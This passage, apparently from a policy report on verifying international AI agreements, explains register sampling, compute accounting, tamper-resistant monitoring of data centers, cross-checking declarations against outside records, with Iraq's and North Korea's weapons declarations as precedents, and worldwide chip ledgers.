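n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so n = 299

The same calculation gives the following numbers of checks for other shares:

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
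| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 90 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |

New START's quota looks small by this standard. If one missile in twenty had carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one such missile. Over three years, the chance would have risen to about 79 percent if the extra warheads had stayed on the same missiles. These odds would not reassure anyone who relied on inspections alone, but they might deter a government that feared the consequences of discovery.

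The length of the register hardly affects the result, so 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or for a million. A short register needs fewer because the inspectors never draw the same entry twice. If three entries out of 300 are false, 189 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But one percent is 100 chips at a site with 10,000 and 10,000 chips at a site with a million. The verifier should therefore decide first how many missing chips would matter, and calculate f from that. A hundred H100s running at 40 percent utilization would take about ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which the draft treaty bans training. Detecting 100 missing chips at a site with 100,000 would take nearly 3,000 checks.

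The formula also assumes that the checks are independent and accurate. Opening 38 servers and reading all 304 chips inside is quicker than opening 299 servers and reading one chip in each. But if the false entries are concentrated in 1 percent of the servers, the inspectors have made only 38 independent checks, and the probability of finding a false entry falls to about 32 percent. Inspectors who recognize a false entry only half the time need 598 checks instead of 299.

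By sampling entries from the register, inspectors can detect missing chips but not extra ones, because an extra chip has no entry. To find extra chips, they have to sample the building instead. They could pick rack positions at random from the construction drawings, go to each one and check whether the register lists what they find there.

Sampling fails if the inspected party can predict or influence which entries are checked. The formula holds only if every false entry is as likely to be selected as a true one. A party that knows the selection in advance can correct those entries, and then 299 checks will find nothing even if a tenth of the other entries are false. If it can keep inspectors out of one hall, their sample covers only the other halls. Inspectors can also weaken the sample, for example by always starting with the racks nearest the door.

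New START offers good protection because the hosts' list was final before the inspectors chose. The choice also has to be unpredictable, and neither government is likely to trust a random number that the other has produced. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for another part of their design, and it would work here too. Each side picks a number and commits to it in sealed form, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and a simple calculation combines the two into one. The result is random if either side picked at random.

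### Compute accounting

After counting the chips, the verifier can check whether the declared uses of the site add up to all the work they did. This is compute accounting. For 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization over 90 days, the total is:

10,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the declared work accounts for 30 percent utilization, but the chips ran at 40 percent. The unexplained ten percentage points amount to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly eight times the limit above which the draft treaty bans training and enough to train two models like DeepSeek-V3. To detect an unexplained 10²⁴ FLOP at this site, the verifier would have to know the utilization to within about 1.3 percentage points. At a site with 100,000 chips, that margin would be 0.13 points.

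Such precision is hard to achieve because low utilization usually has an innocent cause. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and one team may reach 40 percent utilization on a job where a less skilled team reaches 30. Some programs repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the declared job needs. The number format also matters, because ten unexplained percentage points of utilization could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips were using the faster FP8 format.

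To judge whether a declared job accounts for all the work the chips did, the verifier has to estimate the best utilization a competent team could reach with the declared program on that hardware. If the owner reports much lower utilization, either the program is inefficient or the chips also did something else. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, compute accounting can detect a data center that spent a third of its time on undeclared work, but probably not one that spent a fiftieth.

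### Testing a declared use, step by step

Suppose a company declares a 90-day training run on 10,000 H100s, followed by serving the finished model to customers on the same chips. For each job, it declares the program, the data, the chips and the dates. The verifier can test the declaration in four steps.

Sensors at the racks record how much electricity the chips draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. When chips are serving customers, their power use follows demand. The verifier compares the readings with the declared dates and jobs. A week of heavy power use during a period declared idle would be a clear discrepancy.

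Electricity meters are ordinary equipment, but a treaty needs sensors that the inspected party cannot falsify and the verifier cannot use for spying. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable sensors still had to be developed or selected. The bigger problem is predicting how much power a given job should draw. A chip uses electricity to move data as well as to calculate, so readings that fit the declared job may also fit a slightly different one.

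A network tap copies the data passing along a cable without interrupting it. On an optical fiber, this takes only a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light. The verifier can tap the links between the chips or the lines that connect the data center to the outside world.

Taps between the chips capture traces of the calculation itself, but in enormous volumes. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have not yet worked out how to use such data to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job. The lines to the outside carry far less data, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their system for those lines. Taps there make it hard to send results out unnoticed, but they cannot prevent undeclared work inside the building, so the power readings are still necessary. Their main weakness is that they cover only the lines the inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues assume that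 someone else guards the building and has ruled out every other way to communicate.

**Hashed records.** The company will not give a foreign government its customers' conversations or its models, so under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. The company keeps the data, while the verifier stores each hash with its arrival time. If the verifier later asks for the traffic from a certain minute, the company cannot substitute other data, because the hashes would not match.

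Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter on the verifier's line gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the company can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The device also uses random numbers from the coin-flip protocol to overwrite any part of a packet that could carry a hidden message. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

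In April 2026 this was a design on paper with a small software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical line at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that financial regulation and military networks already use the individual components, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also want security specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

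**Partial re-running.** Matching hashes prove that the records are the original ones, but not that the declared program produced them. To test this, the verifier picks some records at random, and the company loads the data into a separate, closely guarded cluster. That cluster repeats the declared calculation and compares the result with the record.

To check work done for customers, the cluster reruns a customer's request on the declared model and checks that the answer matches the original. For a training run, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and the verifier chooses one interval to check. The cluster starts from the copy saved at the beginning of that interval, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end.

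The sampling rule limits how much the verifier must recompute. If the company divides its 90-day run into 10,000 intervals, re-running 299 of them takes about 3 percent of the original computation, or the work of 300 H100s for 90 days. If 1 percent of the intervals were false, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. One percent of the run is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the draft treaty's ban threshold, so the test is sensitive enough for that rule.

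The main unsolved problem is that repeated calculations do not always give exactly the same result. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can change between runs. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could use that tolerance to send out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could send about 0.1 bits this way per token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's answers. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity produces 400 million tokens per second, so in the worst case the owner could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days without failing a re-run.

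Engineers can already reproduce results exactly if they use the same chips and software and process the same number of requests together. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that gives identical results regardless of how requests are grouped, supposedly with very little loss of speed. If every declared job had to use such software and log its settings, re-runs would need much less tolerance for differences in results. They still could not show whether the declared data are genuine. Baker and colleagues call for tests that can recognize programs and data designed to pass a partial re-run, but no such tests exist yet.

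### What a perfect result proves

If all these methods worked and a party with three declared data centers passed every check, the chips would match the register, the power readings would fit the declared jobs, and each re-run would give the recorded result. The verifier could then be confident that the declaration was correct for those three sites and that their chips did no significant work beyond what the party reported.

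Checking three declared sites gives the verifier little or no information about a possible fourth. If the verifier thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of a hidden data center, it should still think so afterwards, because the checks would have given the same results whether or not the hidden site existed. Honest records at the declared sites are weak evidence at best that a government is honest in general, since a government with a hidden data center has a strong incentive to keep its declared ones in order. In Iraq, for example, inspectors found most of the declared reactor fuel, but the government had also run a secret nuclear weapons program.

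More visits and better sensors at the declared sites would not change this. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared computing resources fully outside the scope of their design. To learn about a fourth site, the verifier needs evidence from outside the three it knows about, such as a worldwide count of AI chips or a contradiction between two parties' declarations.

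## Cross-checking declarations for omissions and contradictions

A hidden project needs chips, electricity, money and people. If it takes any of these from a declared site, or buys them from someone who keeps records, two figures that should match may not. The mismatch can have an innocent cause, but it gives the verifier a reason to ask whether something was left undeclared.

### Three kinds of comparison

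A verifier can start by checking the entries in a declaration against one another. Suppose a party declares a site with 10,000 H100s and reports a 90-day training run there of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at full speed in the faster FP8 format, those chips could have done only about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either the party has miscalculated, or undeclared chips took part in the run. A careful party can avoid such contradictions, so this check mostly catches mistakes and careless omissions.

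Successive declarations are harder to keep consistent, because each new figure has to follow from the last:

chips now = chips before + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed

If a site had 10,000 chips in January, then received 1,500, sent away 200 and destroyed 300, it should have 11,000 in April. If the party declares 10,400, it has to explain what happened to the other 600.

After the Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly changed its account of its biological warheads to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. In September 1995 Iraq said it had filled 15 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. It later changed the number to 13 and then to 16. It also declared five warheads filled with anthrax, but laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. In July 1998 Iraqi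 officials suggested that the figures should be swapped, to 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), which contains UNSCOM's final account, notes that Iraq offered no document to support the new version. Honest parties also revise their figures, but they can usually produce the records that led to the change.

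The third comparison uses records that the declaring party does not control, such as a supplier's delivery list, another state's customs data or a power company's meter readings. Iraq declared it had imported 819 long-range missiles. The foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the engine serial numbers, and inspectors looked for those engines in the wreckage of missiles Iraq had destroyed. By November 1997 UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819, and it called the supplier's data "essential" to that result.

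### North Korea's plutonium and waste

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, the nuclear equivalent of a baseline declaration. The report listed a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant was built for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating the plutonium from the waste. North Korea said it had done this only once, in 1990, with damaged fuel rods from a small experimental reactor. It showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to the United Nations, and the figure usually quoted is about 90 grams.

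The inspectors could test this account because plutonium carries traces of its history. It forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and the longer the fuel stays there, the larger the share of heavier plutonium isotopes. Reprocessing separates chemical elements but leaves the mix of isotopes almost unchanged. A little plutonium always remains in the waste, so if the product and the waste came from the same fuel, both should contain the same mix.

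Analysts can also estimate when the plutonium was separated. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the existing americium, and more then builds up at a known rate. After two years, about 9 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed. Plutonium from a single operation in 1990 should therefore give a single date.

By July 1992 the results no longer fitted the declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two main contradictions. The plutonium did not match the time the fuel had supposedly spent in the reactor. It also did not match the waste, so the two could not have come from a single operation, and the agency's analyses suggested there had been several.

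Hans Blix, the agency's director general, explained the problem to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) later published. He compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. Blix could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. He added that errors in such reports are common, and that the agency had cleared up some smaller inconsistencies with North Korea in the normal way.

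The next step was to look for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but according to Blix, each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, 90 grams would leave about 18 cubic meters and five kilograms about 1,000.

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two sites they suspected of holding waste. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Further pictures from that autumn showed another site at Nyongbyon, laid out like a nuclear waste store, being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Blix noted that its layout closely resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha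 in Iraq.

The agency spent several months asking for an informal visit to the building and the covered site to take samples. North Korea replied that both were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its doubts had begun with its own samples and what North Korea had reported, and that it could not then ignore other evidence about where the waste might be.

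On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection. Its safeguards agreements allow such inspections when the information a state has provided is not enough for the agency to do its job, but the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 25 February the Board of Governors saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and called for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

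The board found that North Korea had denied the agency the access it needed to verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that diversion had taken place. In May 1994 Blix warned that his inspectors had also been unable to take proper samples at a North Korean reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). The agency had good evidence that the declaration was false but could not measure how much it left out.

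### Iraq's growth medium

In early 1995 Iraq still said it had never had a biological weapons program. It admitted only to a small research project at one site, Salman Pak, where ten people had produced ten papers on three kinds of bacteria. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM had reviewed the subject in autumn 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance. This meant listing all the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired and comparing the totals with the uses it could demonstrate.

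Growth medium is a nutrient mixture for cultivating bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a factory producing bacteria for weapons would need tonnes of it. Former suppliers told UNSCOM about large sales to Iraq, according to the United Nations (2003). Iraq acknowledged the imports but said they were for hospital laboratories.

In a report circulated in April 1995, UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with its hospitals' use of it (United Nations, 1995). In 1988 alone, a state purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The shipments would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

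The packaging and types of medium also suggested that the shipments were not meant for hospitals. Medium spoils quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally receive it in packs of a kilogram or less, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They included only a few of the types that hospitals need, and not the most common ones. They did include types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq had admitted to studying.

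Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Throughout this period, the health ministry also kept buying small packs through its own import office. In one case, the ministry bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the other body had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same types.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. None had gone to regions without riots, such as the area around Baghdad. The hospitals had received no replacement, although Iraq had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the shipments, but later admitted that it had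 "recreated" those documents.

UNSCOM concluded from this evidence in April that there was a high risk that Iraq had used at least part of the medium for weapons. In May and June Iraq refused to discuss the matter, while other governments sent UNSCOM more documents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of two biological agents but denied having put them into weapons.

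Iraq dropped the denial in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run many of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) gives Iraq's new figures: at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 liters of anthrax and 2,200 liters of aflatoxin, a fungal poison. Iraq said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with these agents.

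The growth medium therefore exposed the production of biological agents, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after a defection. Comparing tonnages could not have shown how many bombs Iraq had filled. UNSCOM also strongly suspected that Iraq had calculated its July production figures to match the missing medium, and in 1998 a team of international experts still could not verify how much medium Iraq had acquired, used or destroyed.

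### What both cases depended on

In both cases the verifier had evidence that the government could not alter. For Iraq it was the suppliers' sales data, from years before anyone thought of comparing them with hospital use, and for North Korea it was the composition of the samples.

The records would have shown little without a physical relation between two declared quantities. The figure of 39 tonnes is useful only to someone who knows how much medium a hospital uses and how long the medium keeps. North Korea's plutonium and waste had to match because one chemical process produces both. A more precise relation can reveal a smaller omission. North Korea's isotope mix was precise enough to cast doubt on a declaration of less than 100 grams of plutonium. The estimate for hospital use was much looser, but Iraq's imports exceeded it nearly two hundredfold. If Iraq had imported 400 kilograms instead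 of 39 tonnes, UNSCOM might well have accepted that a clerk had ordered too much.

The verifier also needed access to test the explanation. UNSCOM could arrive without notice, count drums in the storehouses and question staff. In North Korea, the IAEA could take samples at the declared plant, which is how it discovered the contradiction, but not at the sites where the answer probably lay. UNSCOM and the IAEA had their powers in Iraq because of a war, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, says they are unlikely to be a model for other inspections. North Korea's refusal is a more realistic example of what other inspectors may face.

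### Outside records for an AI declaration

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of records that a government could use without the consent of the state it suspects, including satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial transactions and reports from insiders. Economists already use such data to check official figures, and the paper cites researchers who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high.

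Inspectors can check declared chips against electricity use, much as they can check declared plutonium against waste. A site with 10,000 H100s needs 10 megawatts, or 21,600 megawatt-hours over 90 days. If the power company delivered 28,000 megawatt-hours, the site drew about 13 megawatts on average, and the difference could run another 3,000 chips. It could also come from inefficient cooling or from ordinary servers in the same building. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations until research improves estimates of computation from energy use.

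The following table applies the same reasoning to five items that an AI agreement might require parties to declare.

| Declared item | Outside record | Omission that would show | Innocent causes of the same mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Makers' and dealers' sales records; customs data of exporting states | Chips delivered to the party but missing from its register | Chips in transit or in storage on the baseline date; resale; returns of faulty chips; customs codes that also cover ordinary servers |
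| Power draw | Power company's meter readings; heat visible to satellites | Undeclared chips at a declared site, or work during a period declared idle | Hot weather; inefficient cooling; other equipment in the building; construction work |
| Training runs | Hour-by-hour electricity use; cloud companies' bills; models that the developer releases | A long run missing from the list, or a released model with no declared run behind it | Failed runs that the developer restarted; many small experiments; heavy customer demand; a model built on another company's work |
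| Staff | Payroll tax and visa records; published papers; interviews with former employees | A team left off the roster | Contractors; recent job changes; shared appointments; outdated online profiles |
| Spending | Suppliers' invoices; bank reports; published accounts | Payments for hardware or rented computing power that no declared site received | Payment in advance; contracts over several years; price and exchange-rate changes; different accounting years |

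Innocent causes are so common that a single mismatch will rarely prove anything. Inspectors can test for them, though, because each leaves further records. Chips in transit arrive within weeks, and hot weather raises electricity use at every data center in the region. Iraq's explanation failed this kind of test because it could produce no original delivery papers and nobody had replaced the growth medium that the hospitals had supposedly lost.

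Some declarations can be checked against each other more precisely than others. A chip that a maker has sold to a party should appear on that party's register or in a record of resale or destruction, so even a small gap justifies an inquiry. Spending is a much less precise check, since a payment of $300 million might be for 10,000 chips, or for fewer chips along with a building and several years of electricity. Staff numbers are less precise still, because there is no physical minimum that a verifier could calculate for the number of people a training run needs.

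Whether these records lie outside the party's control depends on the country. In many states the government owns the power company and runs the tax office and customs service. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a foreign government might have to obtain electricity grid data through espionage or measure the grid with its own devices. The best outside records are therefore usually those of companies and governments in other countries. UNMOVIC (2005) counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programs, and each supplier could have kept invoices and shipping papers.

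Someone still has to find the export records. In March 1998 a British minister told Parliament that the government could identify older licenses for exporting growth medium to Iraq only by reading every paper license since August 1990, which he declined to do because of the cost (Hansard 1998). In January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's purchases. An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by requiring exporting states to keep searchable records of chip sales from the baseline date and share them on request.

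### How the chances of exposure combine

A party that makes a false entry has to keep it consistent with every related record, including those it does not know about. Iraq flatly denied trying to order particularly dangerous strains of anthrax, unaware or unconcerned that the prospective supplier had already confirmed the order to UNSCOM. It acknowledged buying four container-filling machines only when UNSCOM produced evidence. It then said that wartime bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak, although it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none of it there.

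Suppose five independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a false entry. Each check then misses it with probability 0.7. As with random checks of a register, the combined chance of exposure is one minus the probability that all of them miss it:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent

Five weak checks together can make a fairly strong one. Wasil and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese" model, because each slice has holes but the next slice may cover them. But the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If three of the five rely on the same meter readings, they succeed or fail together and count as one, leaving the verifier with only three independent checks. The combined chance of detection then falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

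A shared weakness can do more damage. Suppose all five checks sometimes fail for the same reason, such as one government agency supplying all the data. Otherwise they work independently, and each check still exposes 30 percent of false entries across both cases. The table shows the result. A correlation of 0 means that the outcome of one check gives no information about another, and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

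| Chance that all five checks fail for a shared reason | Chance that each check works otherwise | Correlation between any two checks | Combined chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent | 0 | 83 percent |
| 25 percent | 40 percent | 0.14 | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 0.43 | 49 percent |
| 60 percent | 75 percent | 0.64 | 40 percent |
| 70 percent | 100 percent | 1 | 30 percent |

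In every row, a verifier that tested the checks one at a time would find that each exposes 30 percent of false entries. Those tests would not show whether the combined chance of exposing a false entry was 83 percent or only 49. With a 50 percent chance of a shared failure, adding more checks of the same kind would hardly help, because the combined chance could never exceed 50 percent. If the checks were independent, using ten of them would raise it from 83 to 97 percent.

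UNSCOM's work on Iraq's nerve agent VX shows how easily this can happen. In spring 1995 Iraq told inspectors where it had buried one of the main ingredients. Their samples contained the pure chemical, and the pits were roughly the right size for the declared amount. In June the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported that UNSCOM was confident it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. In August UNSCOM obtained a large cache of Iraqi documents, and Iraq then admitted to a much larger VX program. As of October, UNSCOM had no conclusive evidence that Iraq had disposed of all the ingredients. Iraq had chosen what to show inspectors, so the samples and pits, though real, could not reveal what it had kept back.

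Before counting two records as independent, a verifier should ask who made each one and whether that person knew what the record would be compared with. A chip maker's sales list and a foreign customs record are fairly independent, unless the customs officers copied the maker's invoice. A party's electricity bills and its own logs of chip use are probably not independent.

Correlation can also help the verifier. In August 1995 Iraq declared that certain bombs and warheads it had previously listed as chemical weapons had held biological agents, so UNSCOM's accounts for Iraq's chemical munitions no longer balanced. If correcting one figure always creates a discrepancy in another, a false entry that passes one check is more likely to fail the next, and the combined chance of detection can be higher than 83 percent. This is most likely when the declared quantities are tightly linked, as chips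 and electricity are.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of producing an innocent mismatch, about 41 percent of honest entries will show at least one, so the verifier would have to ask about roughly 41 of a party's 100 honestly declared sites. Requiring two mismatches before acting would reduce false alarms to about 8 percent of honest entries, but it would also lower the chance of exposing a false entry from 83 to about 47 percent, even if the checks were fully independent.

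### A project that contradicts nothing

Like inspections of declared sites, these checks cannot detect a hidden project that has no connection with any declared figure. Suppose a country truthfully declares 100,000 chips but runs a second project with chips from its own factories, a separate power supply and people who never worked at a declared site. The suppliers' records would still match the register and the electricity bills would still match the declared chips, so the five checks could not expose the second project, even in combination.

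UNSCOM could account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles because a foreign supplier had their serial numbers. An Iraqi inventory also listed seven missiles that Iraq had built itself. No foreign company had a delivery record for those, inspectors found no wreckage, and UNSCOM never verified what happened to them.

Complete separation is difficult, though, and Iraq's biological program did not achieve it. Iraq built its main factory, Al Hakam, in great secrecy, and no foreign contractor or supplier visited the site. But the factory needed imported growth medium. It also took fermenters (tanks for growing bacteria) from a veterinary laboratory, and Iraq falsified the import papers for another fermenter. Each of these transactions left a record elsewhere. A large AI project would have similar needs, and its staff would probably have studied or worked alongside people whom the verifier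 could interview.

The separation would have to extend to the chips, and very few factories can make advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends following chips from the factory onward and relying less on finding secret data centers. A count that begins at the factory includes every chip made there, whether or not its owner declares it. It would miss any advanced chips that a party made in a secret factory.

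## Counting the AI chips that no declaration covers

A hidden data center can look like a warehouse from outside, but its chips almost certainly came from one of a handful of factories. Many proposals for AI agreements therefore begin with a chip ledger, a running record of how many AI chips have been made, moved, installed or destroyed, and how many are unaccounted for. If the verifier knows how many chips exist and finds most of them at declared sites, the number still unaccounted for is the most that anyone could have hidden.

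### Why proposals follow chips

The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build the most capable models without it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production altogether, because there are so few plants to close.

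Buildings have no such bottleneck, since many companies can put up a suitable hall. Better distributed training methods allow several modest halls to share one training run, and a search would have to find every one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip tracking to keep working if an agreement lowers its compute threshold, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Searches fail sooner as the threshold drops, because small sites look like ordinary commercial buildings.

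Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today because such factories are so large and complex. This could change if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, but even then a secret factory should be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

China's known factories are a more immediate problem. IFP, a Washington research group, estimates China's AI chip output at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Even one percent of several million chips is tens of thousands, and no foreign supplier has a delivery record for them. A ledger that covers China would require inspectors in Chinese factories, or at least good records of the machines and memory those factories import.

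### From the factory to destruction

The ledger has to balance at all times:

chips made = chips at declared sites + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed + chips unexplained

The count starts with silicon wafers, each of which holds dozens of processors. Some always fail testing, so inspectors need to count the rejects as well as the good chips. If a wafer has room for 60 processors and the factory reports 40 good ones, inspectors should be able to see the other 20.

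The verifier can get a second count from different companies at the packaging stage. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the memory makers delivered five million stacks for such chips, enough for a million chips, and the packaging plants report only 950,000 chips. The plants then have to account for the other 250,000 stacks, which may be in storage or in packages that failed. UNSCOM similarly compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with the amount its hospitals could use.

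A finished chip may go through several rounds of testing and make more than one trip before it reaches a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, which summarizes a report by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traced Nvidia chips through trade records. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing plants, and some of those continued to Hong Kong. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, cost or insurance, and their declared import values were suspiciously round numbers. A ledger that relied on the sender's papers would accept such a shipment. It would be safer to keep each chip in the sender's account until the receiver confirms its serial number, and to ask about any chip that stays "in transit" for more than a few weeks.

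Next, a server maker installs the chips in servers, and a data center receives them. The site register then replaces the ledger as the record of these chips, and inspectors can check the register by sampling. Both records need to use the same serial numbers, or a chip could leave the ledger without entering the register.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking chips from fabrication to installation, but a ledger also needs a reliable way to remove chips. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues took from Meta, 20 million chips in constant use would suffer nearly 10,000 hardware failures a day. Most of these would not destroy a chip, but many chips would still be retired. If a party could remove a chip from the ledger just by reporting it as scrap, it could explain away any missing chips by claiming they had been destroyed. As with Iraq's imported missiles, the verifier would want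 to see the remains or have an inspector present when the chips are crushed.

### Knowing the owner without knowing the place

There is no worldwide ledger of AI chips, but Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has compiled a rough substitute from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures in their 2026 paper. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming individual owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

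Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the figure may be in H100-equivalents, since it is close to the world total that other Epoch AI work implies, about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One new chip may equal two or more H100s, so a ledger would need to record both the number and types of chips.

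Many chips have a known owner but no known location. Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centers located about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent. Even if all of those have known owners, at least 12.7 million others have a known owner but no identified building. The survey covered only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a verifier with legal powers would do much better. Most of the known owners are probably big companies that could produce an inventory if their governments required one.

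Ownership records do not show who uses a chip. A company in one country can rent computing power from a data center in another, and the chips will still be recorded as the owner's. To learn what the chips were used for, the verifier would need the data center's customer records.

### What an error of 0.05 percent means

An accountant would be pleased to reconcile a stock of 20 million items to within 0.05 percent. For a chip ledger that error would be:

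20.2 million × 0.0005 = 10,100 chips

If these were H100s working together at 40 percent utilization, they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about three days. The table gives the same calculation for other errors. Its last column uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for the ban that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre each propose.

| Error in the ledger | Missing chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
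|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | 202 | about 145 days | about 400 years |
| 0.01 percent | 2,020 | about 14 days | about 40 years |
| 0.05 percent | 10,100 | about 3 days | about 8 years |
| 1 percent | 202,000 | about 3.5 hours | about 145 days |

How precise a ledger must be depends on the rule it is used to enforce. The verifier could tolerate an error of 0.05 percent with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, even an error of 0.001 percent leaves enough chips uncounted to break the rule within half a year. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is less than one millionth of the world's stock, and no count of existing chips could be that exact.

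These are worst cases, since most missing chips would be broken, miscounted or scattered among unconnected owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use the unexplained total only as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is currently too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform even 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

Better estimates of the total would not solve this, because in a ledger of totals a shortage in one country can cancel a surplus in another. A ledger kept by serial number avoids that problem, since the verifier can question the last known holder of each missing chip. An error of 0.05 percent or less may be achievable for chips made after such a ledger starts, but older chips are much harder to account for.

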